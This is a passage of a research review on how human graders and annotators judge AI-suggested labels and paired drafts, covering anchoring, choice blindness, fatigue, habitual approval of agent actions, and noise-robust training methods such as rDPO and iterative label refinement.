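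To measure anchoring, researchers need some people to judge the same material without any suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) did this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community health during the Covid-19 pandemic. Annotators read each excerpt and ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" as a reason for getting vaccinated.

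Five people labelled each excerpt in each version of the task. The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's suggested labels in a line of text under the excerpt. A third saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI. A fourth group saw a form with GPT-4's labels already highlighted, which made them easiest to accept. Everyone could add or reject labels.

The suggestions did not save time. Annotators took 54.3 seconds per excerpt in the control group, 78 with the text suggestions, 78.8 with the AI note and 66.2 with the highlighted labels. The comparison is a little unfair because the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. If that rating took about 12 seconds, the highlighted labels made no difference to annotation time. Annotators with text suggestions took about 12 seconds longer than those with highlighted labels, even though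 both groups answered the extra question, so some of the delay came from reading the labels and copying them into the form.

The effect on the labels was much bigger. Schroeder and colleagues counted a label as the crowd's decision if at least three of the five annotators chose it, then measured how much the crowd's labels overlapped with GPT-4's. They repeated this with stricter thresholds.

| Annotators who had to agree | Overlap with GPT-4, no suggestions | Overlap with GPT-4, with its suggestions |
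|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighted labels produced the highest rate of full agreement, at 38%. Suggestions from a different model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a weaker but still large effect, with 65% overlap at the lowest threshold.

The researchers then graded GPT-4's labels against the crowd's, as a developer might when testing a model. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the right labels and gives fewer wrong ones. GPT-4 averaged .47 against people who had worked alone and .79 against people who had seen its text suggestions, although its labels were the same in both cases. Llama's score rose from .44 to .79 in the same way.

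GPT-4's text suggestions also changed which labels people applied. People working alone applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive for vaccination. With the suggestions, people applied it to 19, and it tied for second most common. A health department reading the two sets of results would draw different conclusions about why people got vaccinated.

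The experiment shows that agreement between people and a model means little once the people have seen the model's answer, and the same problem applies to acceptance rates in a grading loop. It doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The task is subjective, unassisted annotators agreed with each other only poorly to moderately, and suggestions may remind people of labels they had forgotten among the 20. Annotators with suggestions also felt more confident and failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others.

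### Experts, and suggestions that help

Experts can also be swayed by the labels they are shown. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four specialists in international policy labelled the topics in transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. Each specialist labelled one transcript alone and another that already had GPT-4's labels, which they were told to check and correct. Their average agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, was 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they started from its labels.

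It rose for all four specialists, but very unevenly, from 59.6% to 62.2% for one and from 29.0% to 84.4% for another. They labelled different transcripts in the two conditions, so the individual figures are rough. Unlike Schroeder and colleagues' annotators, these experts got much faster, going from 96.4 to 225 words per minute on average, excluding one person whose work was interrupted. They may have saved time without checking less, or they may have been faster because they checked less.

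Suggestions can also make labels more accurate. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 students to decide whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned government measures against the pandemic, or were unrelated to them. Four experts had already labelled some of the tweets. Students without suggestions matched the experts on 71% of these tweets, compared with 91% for students given suggestions from a fixed model and 83% for students whose model was repeatedly retrained on their own labels.

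The 91% was measured on the experts' tweets, which the model had also been trained on, so its suggestions were right 97% of the time. Students who accepted every suggestion would have scored higher than 91%. On tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time.

The acceptance rate is more reassuring, because it suggests that students with the fixed model were judging the suggestions. They accepted 73% in the first round and 72% in the second, and they made hundreds of corrections, many of them to tweets that contained a word like "measures" but had nothing to do with policy. If they accepted about nine in ten suggestions on the experts' tweets, they accepted about two thirds on the others, which is close to how often the model was right. The researchers had to remove one student who accepted almost everything in under a second per tweet.

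Following a suggestion can do harm only when the suggestion is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, reports that people made the wrong decision more often after a wrong AI suggestion than with no suggestion at all. In several versions of the task, crowdworkers followed wrong suggestions more than tutors did. People also relied more on wrong suggestions when the AI gave a written explanation. Feedback drafts may have the same effect, since they consist almost entirely of explanation.

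### Do these results carry over to pairs?

All of these experiments involve a single suggested label, whereas a grader comparing drafts sees two suggestions. When the drafts disagree, the grader can't follow both, and may look at the student's work again. Two drafts that agree act much like one suggestion, perhaps a more convincing one. If Llama and GPT-4o both accept a faulty step in a proof, a grader could easily take that as confirmation. Anchoring should therefore be weaker where the drafts differ than where they agree, and a preference pair doesn't record the points of agreement anyway.

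*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes people checking factual claims with help from a model. When they saw the model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided people on the claims the model had got wrong. Showing them two such outputs with opposite verdicts seemed to reduce the problem.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a layout closer to a preference pair. For 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People could choose either answer or give their own. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it had answered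 incorrectly.

Seeing two candidates didn't measurably make people do worse on the questions that the model got wrong, whereas single suggestions did in the other experiments. It didn't help people catch the model's mistakes much either. These questions had correct answers, though, while a comment to a student can be good or bad in many ways at once.

### Choice blindness

Wu ran the most direct test on preference pairs, adapting psychology experiments on choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph, and most of them explained why they had chosen it. Wu recruited 50 online workers to compare 20 pairs of AI responses each, from Anthropic's public preference data. After some choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 pairs, the page instead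 showed the response the person had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants didn't report any of their four. One participant had chosen a correct explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". When shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

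The written reasons suggest that the original choices had some meaning in at least a third of the cases. In 34.5%, the reason fitted the response the person had really chosen, although a different one was on the screen. In 21% it fitted the swapped response, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it"). Some people may have noticed the swap without saying so. Counting answers to a questionnaire at the end, 40% of participants showed some awareness of it. AI raters sorted the reasons into these categories, with some manual checking.

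The setting also made the swap hard to notice. The page showed only one response, without a letter to identify it or a way to look back at the other. A grading tool that keeps both responses visible gives people a better chance of noticing a swap. Because the swap came after the click, the experiment doesn't show that people's original choices were wrong.

It does undermine checking a label by asking the grader about it afterwards. A grader shown a comment labelled "you chose this" may well defend it even if they didn't choose it. If a bug in the tool recorded the wrong draft, the graders' explanations would probably not reveal the error. Asking for a second judgement is a better check if the earlier choice stays hidden, as it did in the three-day repeats.

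### Judging before the drafts appear

The surest way to prevent anchoring is to collect annotators' judgements before showing them a model's suggestions. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling project at the language-learning company Duolingo that did this. Annotators decided what a sentence reveals about its speaker, such as their age or whether they eat meat, before anyone considered the model's labels for quality control. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the model and the annotator disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Gao and colleagues chose this design partly because of the findings of Choi and colleagues and Schroeder and colleagues. They didn't test a version that showed the suggestions first, so they can't say how much anchoring the design prevented.

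An accept-or-reject loop can't copy this fully, because a grader who writes a comment before seeing the drafts has already done the work the drafts were meant to save. The grader could instead type a few words about the main problem, such as "assumes independence", before the drafts appear, which might keep most of the benefit. If that takes five seconds, it raises the break-even acceptance rate in the earlier example from 37.5% to about 42%. It would also record what the grader thought before reading either draft, which the developer could compare with the comment that went out. Nobody seems to have tried this with paired drafts, so its effect is a guess.

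Hiding the drafts on a small random share of answers takes less work and properly measures their influence on graders. The tool would still generate both drafts for those answers. Someone who doesn't know which answers had visible drafts could then read all the comments and count how many point out a mistake that both drafts missed. If graders do this much more often when the drafts are hidden, the drafts are anchoring them.

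In round 5 of the probability course, withholding drafts on 5% of answers would have meant writing about 43 comments from scratch. By the earlier estimate, each would have taken about five seconds longer than with a draft, so the experiment would have added less than four minutes. But a percentage estimated from 43 comments is accurate only to within about 15 points, so a course would need several rounds to detect anything but a large effect.

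### When the best response isn't on the screen

Choi and colleagues' first experiment best illustrates confinement. Before labelling anything, the four specialists had to decide which topics the interviews covered. Two started with a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had written, and two started without one. The pair with the list mostly merged or deleted topics instead of adding new ones and ended up with 12 between them, while the pair without it found 27.

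All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4's list had missed five of these entirely, including policing and surveillance, which the specialists insisted on keeping although it came up in only a small part of the transcripts. The exact numbers don't mean much, because each side had only two people, each working on an assigned interview. The assisted pair's behaviour is still informative, because nothing stopped them from adding topics. They were editing an existing list, and people doing that tend to work with what is already on it.

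Graders in the probability course often wrote their own comments, so they clearly didn't feel limited to the drafts. There is a greater risk that the drafts influenced them on the remaining answers, where a draft was good enough to send and the grader had no reason to think of a better comment. Analyzing the clicks can't reveal these cases, because the grader made an honest and correct choice between the two drafts. Withholding drafts can reveal them by showing what graders write on their own.

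Making it easy to reject both candidates should help with the more obvious failures. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Half only had to mark the wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections rejected fewer figures and missed more errors.

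They also rejected fewer figures that were right, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). Extra effort made people accept more suggestions, both good and bad. Whether that lowers accuracy depends on how good the suggestions are. It could do a lot of harm in a grading loop where both drafts are often unsuitable, because graders who don't click on a draft have to write for two minutes instead.

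The same experiment found that people with favourable views of AI accepted more errors than sceptics did. Performance bonuses made no difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions in a row. The kind of error mattered most. People caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke one of the task's definitions. A grader skimming a draft would probably catch a typo but might miss a misused theorem.

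A one-click "neither" button that queues the answer for later would let graders reject both drafts without having to write a comment immediately. Someone would still have to write the comment, but the grader's decision would no longer depend on whether they felt like writing at that moment. The button should also record an explicit rejection, which a programmer who ignores the suggestions and keeps typing does not provide.

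Even then, some people will pick a winner from two bad candidates. In *PARIKSHA*, when annotators had marked both answers as containing made-up information, they still preferred one in 53% of comparisons. An AI judge did so in 87%. These choices aren't necessarily mistakes, because one made-up answer can be less harmful than another. But if the loop sends the winner to a student, the tool should also have reviewers judge whether the draft is fit to send, as Airbnb's did.

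## Does judgement get worse as the decisions pile up?

Programmers tend to approve more of an AI system's work the longer they use it. It is much less certain whether their judgement also gets worse, and hardly anyone has measured this for the paired choices that DPO trains on.

A grader who reads 80 pairs of drafts in one evening may get tired and stop reading properly. Over a semester, the same grader's standards may drift, so that a comment that seemed too blunt in September seems fine in November. Even a well-rested grader may fall into habitual approval, where after fifty acceptable drafts in a row they expect the next one to be acceptable and send it half-read.

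| | What the click log would show | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | More first-position clicks and less consistent answers as a session goes on, with recovery after a break | Harder items late in the session |
| Drift | Different answers to the same pairs in different weeks, mostly in one direction, with little change inside a session | New guidelines, or a grader who has learned something |
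| Habitual approval | More drafts sent unchanged, with fewer edits and rejections, and no recovery after a break | Better drafts |

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gives an example of drift. Two annotators marked instances of a rhetorical device in research papers as annoying or not, in random order. For recent papers, one annotator's "annoying" rate rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch, so tiredness is an unlikely cause. But the researchers had analysed the first batch before the second began, and knowing the results could also have changed the annotator's judgements.

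### How long is a long run?

A tired grader might click the first draft over and over, leaving long runs in the log. Suppose the tool orders the drafts at random, each choice is independent of the last, and the grader takes the first draft with probability $p$. After every first choice, the run ends with probability $1-p$, so its mean length is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

If a grader has no order bias, their runs of first choices average 2 in length. At 86%, the share of votes that went to the top completion in *Copilot Arena*, the average is about 7. Long runs alone are therefore a sign of order bias, which a fresh grader can have too, but runs that get longer over a session suggest fatigue. If the average run rises from 2.5 in the first half hour to 5 in the last, the share of first choices has risen from 60% to 80%.

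When choices are independent, run length adds no information beyond the share of choices that go to the first draft, and plotting that share over the session is simpler. Runs are useful when they are longer than expected from the share. For example, someone who picks the first draft 20 times and then the second draft 20 times has an even split but a mean run of 20.

One choice can affect the next even when the annotator isn't tired. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three datasets that giving an item one label can make an annotator more or less likely to give the next item the same label. Run lengths are also noisy. At 86%, a session of 100 clicks contains only about 12 runs of first choices, and their mean length could easily be anywhere from 4 to 11. A developer would have to pool many sessions before reading much into a change.

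### Falling agreement among three annotators

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, looked for signs of this kind in a real labelling project. Three students who were native Setswana speakers labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets, each at their own pace.

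The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by labelling at random. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, that means two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. The average run of identical labels in a row also grew, from about 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, which the researchers interpret as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

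The run lengths are less alarming than they look. If each label is independent of the previous ones, the mean run length is $1/(1-\sum p_i^2)$, where $p_i$ is the share of each label. The final dataset was 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so an annotator who considered every tweet afresh would average runs of about 1.6 tweets. For a batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets, the same annotator would average 1.85. Still, all three students labelled the same tweets, and run lengths grew much more clearly for two of them than for the third, so a change in the tweets probably isn't the whole explanation.

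Labelling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the biggest speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement held steady. The biggest fall in agreement, from 0.82 to 0.64 between batches 4 and 5, came after speed had levelled off.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for tweets whose labels were more than a day apart. In the last batch, as the end of the semester approached, the average gap was over 20 days. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same moment have similar energy and interpret borderline cases similarly. The students might also have been sitting together and talking, which would raise agreement without improving the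 labels. Because the early batches had the short gaps, the study can't separate the effect of the gaps from the effect of weeks of repetitive work.

Agreement clearly fell, but tiredness, drift or busy students could explain it. The study also had only three annotators, who were labelling the sentiment of single tweets. Somebody choosing between two responses has no "neutral" label to default to, so inattention would have to show up differently, such as by always clicking the same side.

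### Fatigue in preference pairs

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) gives a rare direct figure for fatigue in side-by-side comparisons of AI responses. Five professional annotators who made simple A-or-B choices had a "quality degradation rate" of 0.08 per hour. Five others, who used sliders for support and opposition, Du's own method, had a rate of 0.03.

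Relying on these numbers would be unwise, because Du doesn't define the quality measure or give error margins, and is promoting the method that came out ahead. If 0.08 means eight percentage points of accuracy, an annotator who started at 80% would fall to 56% after three hours. That is barely better than guessing, which is hard to believe of trained professionals.

Other researchers have had to assume what fatigue does. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that considers annotators' mood and fatigue when assigning work, but tests it on simulated annotators whose fatigue rises after set numbers of labels. There is little evidence on DPO pairs, and no published study seems to have checked whether people's paired choices become less accurate over long sessions.

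### Approving by habit

Better figures exist for AI agents that ask permission before they act. By default, the coding agent Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and gives "approval fatigue" as a reason for replacing many of them with an automatic check. The rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve 93% of the requests if 93% were harmless.

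Users' own accounts are more informative. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate, since people don't like to admit it. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, which an accept-or-reject loop does when it trains on them.

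Experience also changes how people supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. Some have evidently switched from approving every step to watching and intervening, which may be a better use of their attention.

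The best long-term evidence comes from code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's record, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

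Reviewers weren't simply getting more lenient, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' changes didn't get smaller either. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, and all the main agents received updates during the period. They argue that the drop in comments suggests habit, because a reviewer whose trust had risen for good reason would still inspect just as closely. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a careful reviewer would also have less to comment on if the code had improved.

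The results from Woodrow and colleagues' grading course are ambiguous in the same way. Acceptance rose within each offering but dropped back when the second one began. Habitual approval could explain this if most graders in the second offering were new, but so could easier problems or a few graders with different tastes. Approval doesn't always grow with exposure. In the experiment with AI drafts on a machine learning course, assistants used the drafts less as the semester went on. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, good or bad early suggestions made no difference to how people handled later ones, though its ten screens may be too few to form a habit.

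### When many people shift the same way

If tired labellers make random mistakes, more data can make up for them, though collecting it costs money. Mistakes that lean in one direction are worse, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that working conditions could produce them. Many paid labellers work for the same few contractors, with similar schedules, pay and exposure to upsetting material, so strain could push many of them towards the same kind of response.

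Suppose rested people prefer response A to response B with probability $p_0$, and strained people with probability $p_0+\delta$. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from strained people, the average preference in the data is

$$p_0 + f\delta$$

If 20% of labels are made under strain, and strain shifts those choices 15 points toward one output, a pair that should be a toss-up comes out at 53%. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would only measure that 53% more precisely.

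This holds even if people choose independently of each other, as long as their choices shift in the same direction. Correlation between people is a separate problem, which makes the shift harder to measure but no larger. If labellers work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, 1,000 people supply only as much information as 48 independent ones.

Training can magnify a bias of three percentage points. To fit a preference of 53% instead of 50%, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ has to make A about 3.3 times as likely relative to B as it was under the reference model. Spread over 100 tokens, that is only about 1% per token, but training pushes in the same direction on every pair where strain biases the choice towards the same trait.

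These values are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that strained labellers favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They propose a way to test this but present no new evidence that the effect exists. Most of the evidence for strain comes from content moderation, where workers look at violent or abusive material. Much less is public about people who compare AI responses.

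The proposed pilot would measure the emotional style of answers from three versions of one model to 200 prompts. It would test whether the measurements work, but it couldn't trace any difference back to the labellers. That would require records of individual labellers' choices over time. If those choices stayed stable after accounting for changes in topic, model and guidelines, that would count against the hypothesis.

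A grading course could produce a milder version without any distressing content. If 13 assistants rush to meet the same deadline, they may all start to favour the shorter draft. They would still agree with each other, so measuring agreement wouldn't reveal the problem. Comparing their choices on deadline night with their choices on the same pairs a week later might reveal it.

### Checks and breaks

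Hidden repeats are the most direct test of consistency, but they need a baseline. In the three-day repeats from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, overall consistency was only 68%, so a grader who reverses a third of their choices isn't necessarily tired. The useful comparison is between repeats early and late in a session. Reliably detecting a fall from 68% to 55% would take roughly 215 early repeats and 215 late ones. At 45 seconds each, that is more than five hours of work, which a course would have to spread across many graders. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* describes a lighter routine, with 30 hidden repeats per annotator, at least ten other pairs between a pair and its repeat, and a check for circular choices.

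Known-answer items test whether people are paying attention at all. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) included pairs of identical responses in a similarity-rating task, and annotators gave them the top rating in 16 of 16 cases in one round and 15 of 16 in the next. Such easy items catch only gross inattention, but that does occur. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements from a task of about half an hour because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

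A harder version would suit a grading loop better. The tool could occasionally plant the same kind of mathematical error in a draft comment, and withhold the comment if the grader tries to send it. Because the planted errors would be equally serious all semester, better drafts couldn't explain a falling catch rate, an explanation Yu and colleagues couldn't rule out. About 80 planted errors early in the semester and 80 later, pooled across graders, would usually be enough to detect a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 60%.

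Response times are easy to log but can be misleading. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that labelling times drop over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session, most likely because people are learning the task. Given this and the Setswana results, a gradual speed-up is weak evidence of carelessness. A minimum response time is a safer check, because someone who clicks after three seconds can't have compared two drafts that each take 20 seconds to read.

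There is little evidence on how long a session should be or how much a break helps, though session limits and breaks are both sensible. The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* rested for two days between phases, but no comparison group worked straight through. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest a break or a discussion of the guidelines when an annotator's mean run exceeds 1.8, and repeating a few training items at the start of each batch, but they tested neither suggestion. Their threshold wouldn't work for pairs, because a careful grader choosing between two randomly ordered drafts has a mean run of 2 and would exceed it constantly.

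A night's sleep may not help graders who approve out of habit. Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect work after a long streak of approvals, but these remedies are also untested. A grading tool could suggest breaks at random times and compare how often graders catch planted errors just before and just after, to show which remedy is needed. Graders who improve after a break were probably tired, and if they don't improve, rotation is more promising.

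## What happens when the person cannot reliably tell which candidate is better?

If a grader sometimes clicks the wrong draft at random, a model trained with DPO learns the right preference more weakly. If the grader's mistakes favour one kind of draft, such as the friendlier one, DPO trains the model to write that kind of draft.

Suppose careful graders would prefer draft A to draft B 90% of the time, and hurried clicking flips 36% of the labels at random, the rate estimated earlier from *Copilot Arena*'s votes. A then wins $0.9 \times 0.64 + 0.1 \times 0.36$, or about 61%, of the recorded comparisons. In general, if $p$ is the careful preference and $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, the recorded preference is

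$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

| Careful preference for A | Recorded preference | Score gap without flips | Score gap with 36% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52.8% | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 61.2% | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 63.7% | 4.60 | 0.56 |

Graders still choose the better draft more often as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, but strong preferences shrink the most. A draft that 99% of careful graders would reject, perhaps because it describes a false proof as correct, looks little worse in the data than one that 90% would reject.

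Labeling mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. Suppose the better draft is the blunter one in 40% of pairs, and graders flip 60% of those labels because the other draft sounds kinder. They flip only 20% of the rest. The overall flip rate is still 36%, but most of the labels in the first group now favor the worse draft, so DPO learns to prefer it in those pairs.

### Correcting for random mistakes

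Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss that cancels random flips on average. Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), replaces the ordinary loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss for the pair as recorded and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the labels swapped. In the earlier worked example, those losses were 0.554 and 0.854. With a flip rate of 36%, a correct click now has a loss of 0.169 and a flipped click has a loss of 1.240. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives 0.554, exactly the loss from a clean label.

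The correction makes every click push the model harder, without identifying which clicks are mistaken, and relies on correct clicks being more common. This makes training noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that rDPO therefore needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels. At an error rate of 36%, that is about 13 times as much.

rDPO also assumes that every pair has the same chance of a flip, that this chance is below half, and that the developer knows it. In practice, the developer would try several rates and see which works best on held-out data. In a test on writing positive film reviews, Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels. DPO's reviews ended with an average score of 0.88 from a sentiment model, while rDPO's scored 0.99, as high as DPO's with clean labels. But the researchers had flipped the labels at random and at a known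 rate, so the test met the method's assumptions by design.

In a more recent test, the correction recovered only part of the loss. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons with some labels flipped at random. A reward model then compared its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% would mean the two did equally well. DPO's win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. rDPO, given the true flip rate, reached 49.4% and 40.0%.

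rDPO has a more basic problem when mistakes follow a pattern. In simulations, Luo and colleagues tied the flipped labels to a feature unrelated to the true preference, then measured the angle between each method's learned preference and the true one. The average error was 0.591 for DPO and 0.592 for rDPO, compared with 0.153 for training on correct labels. rDPO partly restored the strength of the preference but did not correct its direction.

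Luo and colleagues' own method weights each comparison separately, giving less weight to those where the model strongly disagrees with the label. In the language model test, it won 53% to 55% of comparisons at every flip rate. It won 52.8% with no labels flipped, so much of its advantage comes from something other than repairing the added mistakes. It flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones. In the simulations with patterned flips, its angle error was 0.566, barely better than DPO's.

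*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance of a flip from the content of each pair. A grading tool could add the drafts' positions and the response time to this estimate, but the correction would only be as good as the developer's guess about what causes mistakes.

Collecting only one click per pair also limits how well any method can detect flipped clicks. Suppose 90% of careful graders prefer A, and a click is as likely to be flipped as not. Luo and colleagues prove that even a program that knows the true preference would be wrong about whether a click was flipped at least 10% of the time. If careful graders split 60 to 40, it would be wrong at least 40% of the time. The log records a slip and an honest minority opinion identically, so telling them apart requires a second judgement.

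### Using the comparison to repair the examples

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied a case where people can neither write reliable answers nor reliably compare them. In most of their experiments, a small language model stood in for the unreliable person. They trained it on correct answers to half of a dataset, had it write answers to the other half, and used those answers for supervised fine-tuning of a larger model. A second copy of the small model, trained to pick the better of two answers, then supplied comparisons for DPO.

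The tasks were school mathematics problems, database queries, and a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the model should refuse. The supervisors had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the models they supervised had 7 or 70 billion.

The larger models outperformed the small models whose answers they imitated, but fell well short of what they achieved by imitating correct answers. Applying DPO after imitation added little or nothing, and sometimes made the models worse. On the mathematics task, DPO did help when a perfect judge made the comparisons, so the unreliable comparisons were a large part of the problem.

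Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a dilemma over $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With a small $\beta$, the model overfitted to the judge's mistakes. A large $\beta$ prevented this but also kept the model close to a reference model that had already learned the supervisor's errors.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to improve the examples that the model imitates:

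1. Split the examples in half and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the other half, where it can't repeat errors it has memorized.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer if the supervisor prefers the new one, changing at most 15% of the dataset per round.
5. Train a fresh model to imitate the revised examples.

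The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved with a 2-billion-parameter supervisor.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| rDPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| DPO on new answers paired with the original examples | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

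The differences are only a few points, but refinement also beat DPO in the other three combinations of task and model size. rDPO did no better than DPO, probably because the small model's mistakes weren't random. The third row is the most informative for accept-or-reject loops because that version of DPO, like refinement, compared a model's answer against an existing one, yet it still got worse over the rounds. This suggests that how training used the judgements mattered more than which answers the supervisor compared.

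An unreliable supervisor can still improve a dataset. Suppose that only the existing answer is right for 100 prompts, and only the new answer is right for another 100. A supervisor who picks the right answer 64% of the time repairs 64 examples and spoils 36, for a net gain of 28. Each spoiled example is one among thousands that the next model imitates, and a later round may replace it. In DPO, the same mistake pushes the model directly away from the better answer.

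The comparisons are still necessary. When Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of examples in each round without consulting the supervisor, performance fell on every task.

They also ran a study with people, using a 70-billion-parameter model and 1,000 general instructions. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each answer and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a "random forest", described a natural forest missing from maps. A worker later replaced this with the model's description of the machine learning method. Over two rounds of 1,000 comparisons per method, refinement improved the model more than DPO did. DPO with a small $\beta$ improved the model quickly and then stalled.

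The human results looked most like the simulations with poor examples and good comparisons. The workers could apparently tell which answer was better even in a hurry. Most of the evidence that refinement works when judges often can't tell which answer is better therefore comes from small models, whose mistakes may differ from people's.

The method doesn't transfer directly to a grading loop, because a new student answer has no existing comment to compare with the draft. Graders could compare drafts with comments from earlier terms, but that would add labelling work. A simpler option is to add accepted drafts to the collection of past comments, limit how many enter per round, and retrain by imitation. It is an open question whether this would beat DPO on the same clicks.

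Developers who keep using DPO can at least discard uncertain judgements. When Ye and colleagues used all the small model's comparisons, accuracy on the mathematics task was 32% after one round. When they kept only the 15% of comparisons with the highest confidence, it was 36%. An ordinary click doesn't record confidence, but a separate button for "clearly better" would.

### Does choosing between two outputs still supervise the model?

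A grader who can't tell which output is better can still pick one. If they tend to pick the output the model was already more likely to produce, training on their choices mostly reinforces what the model already does.

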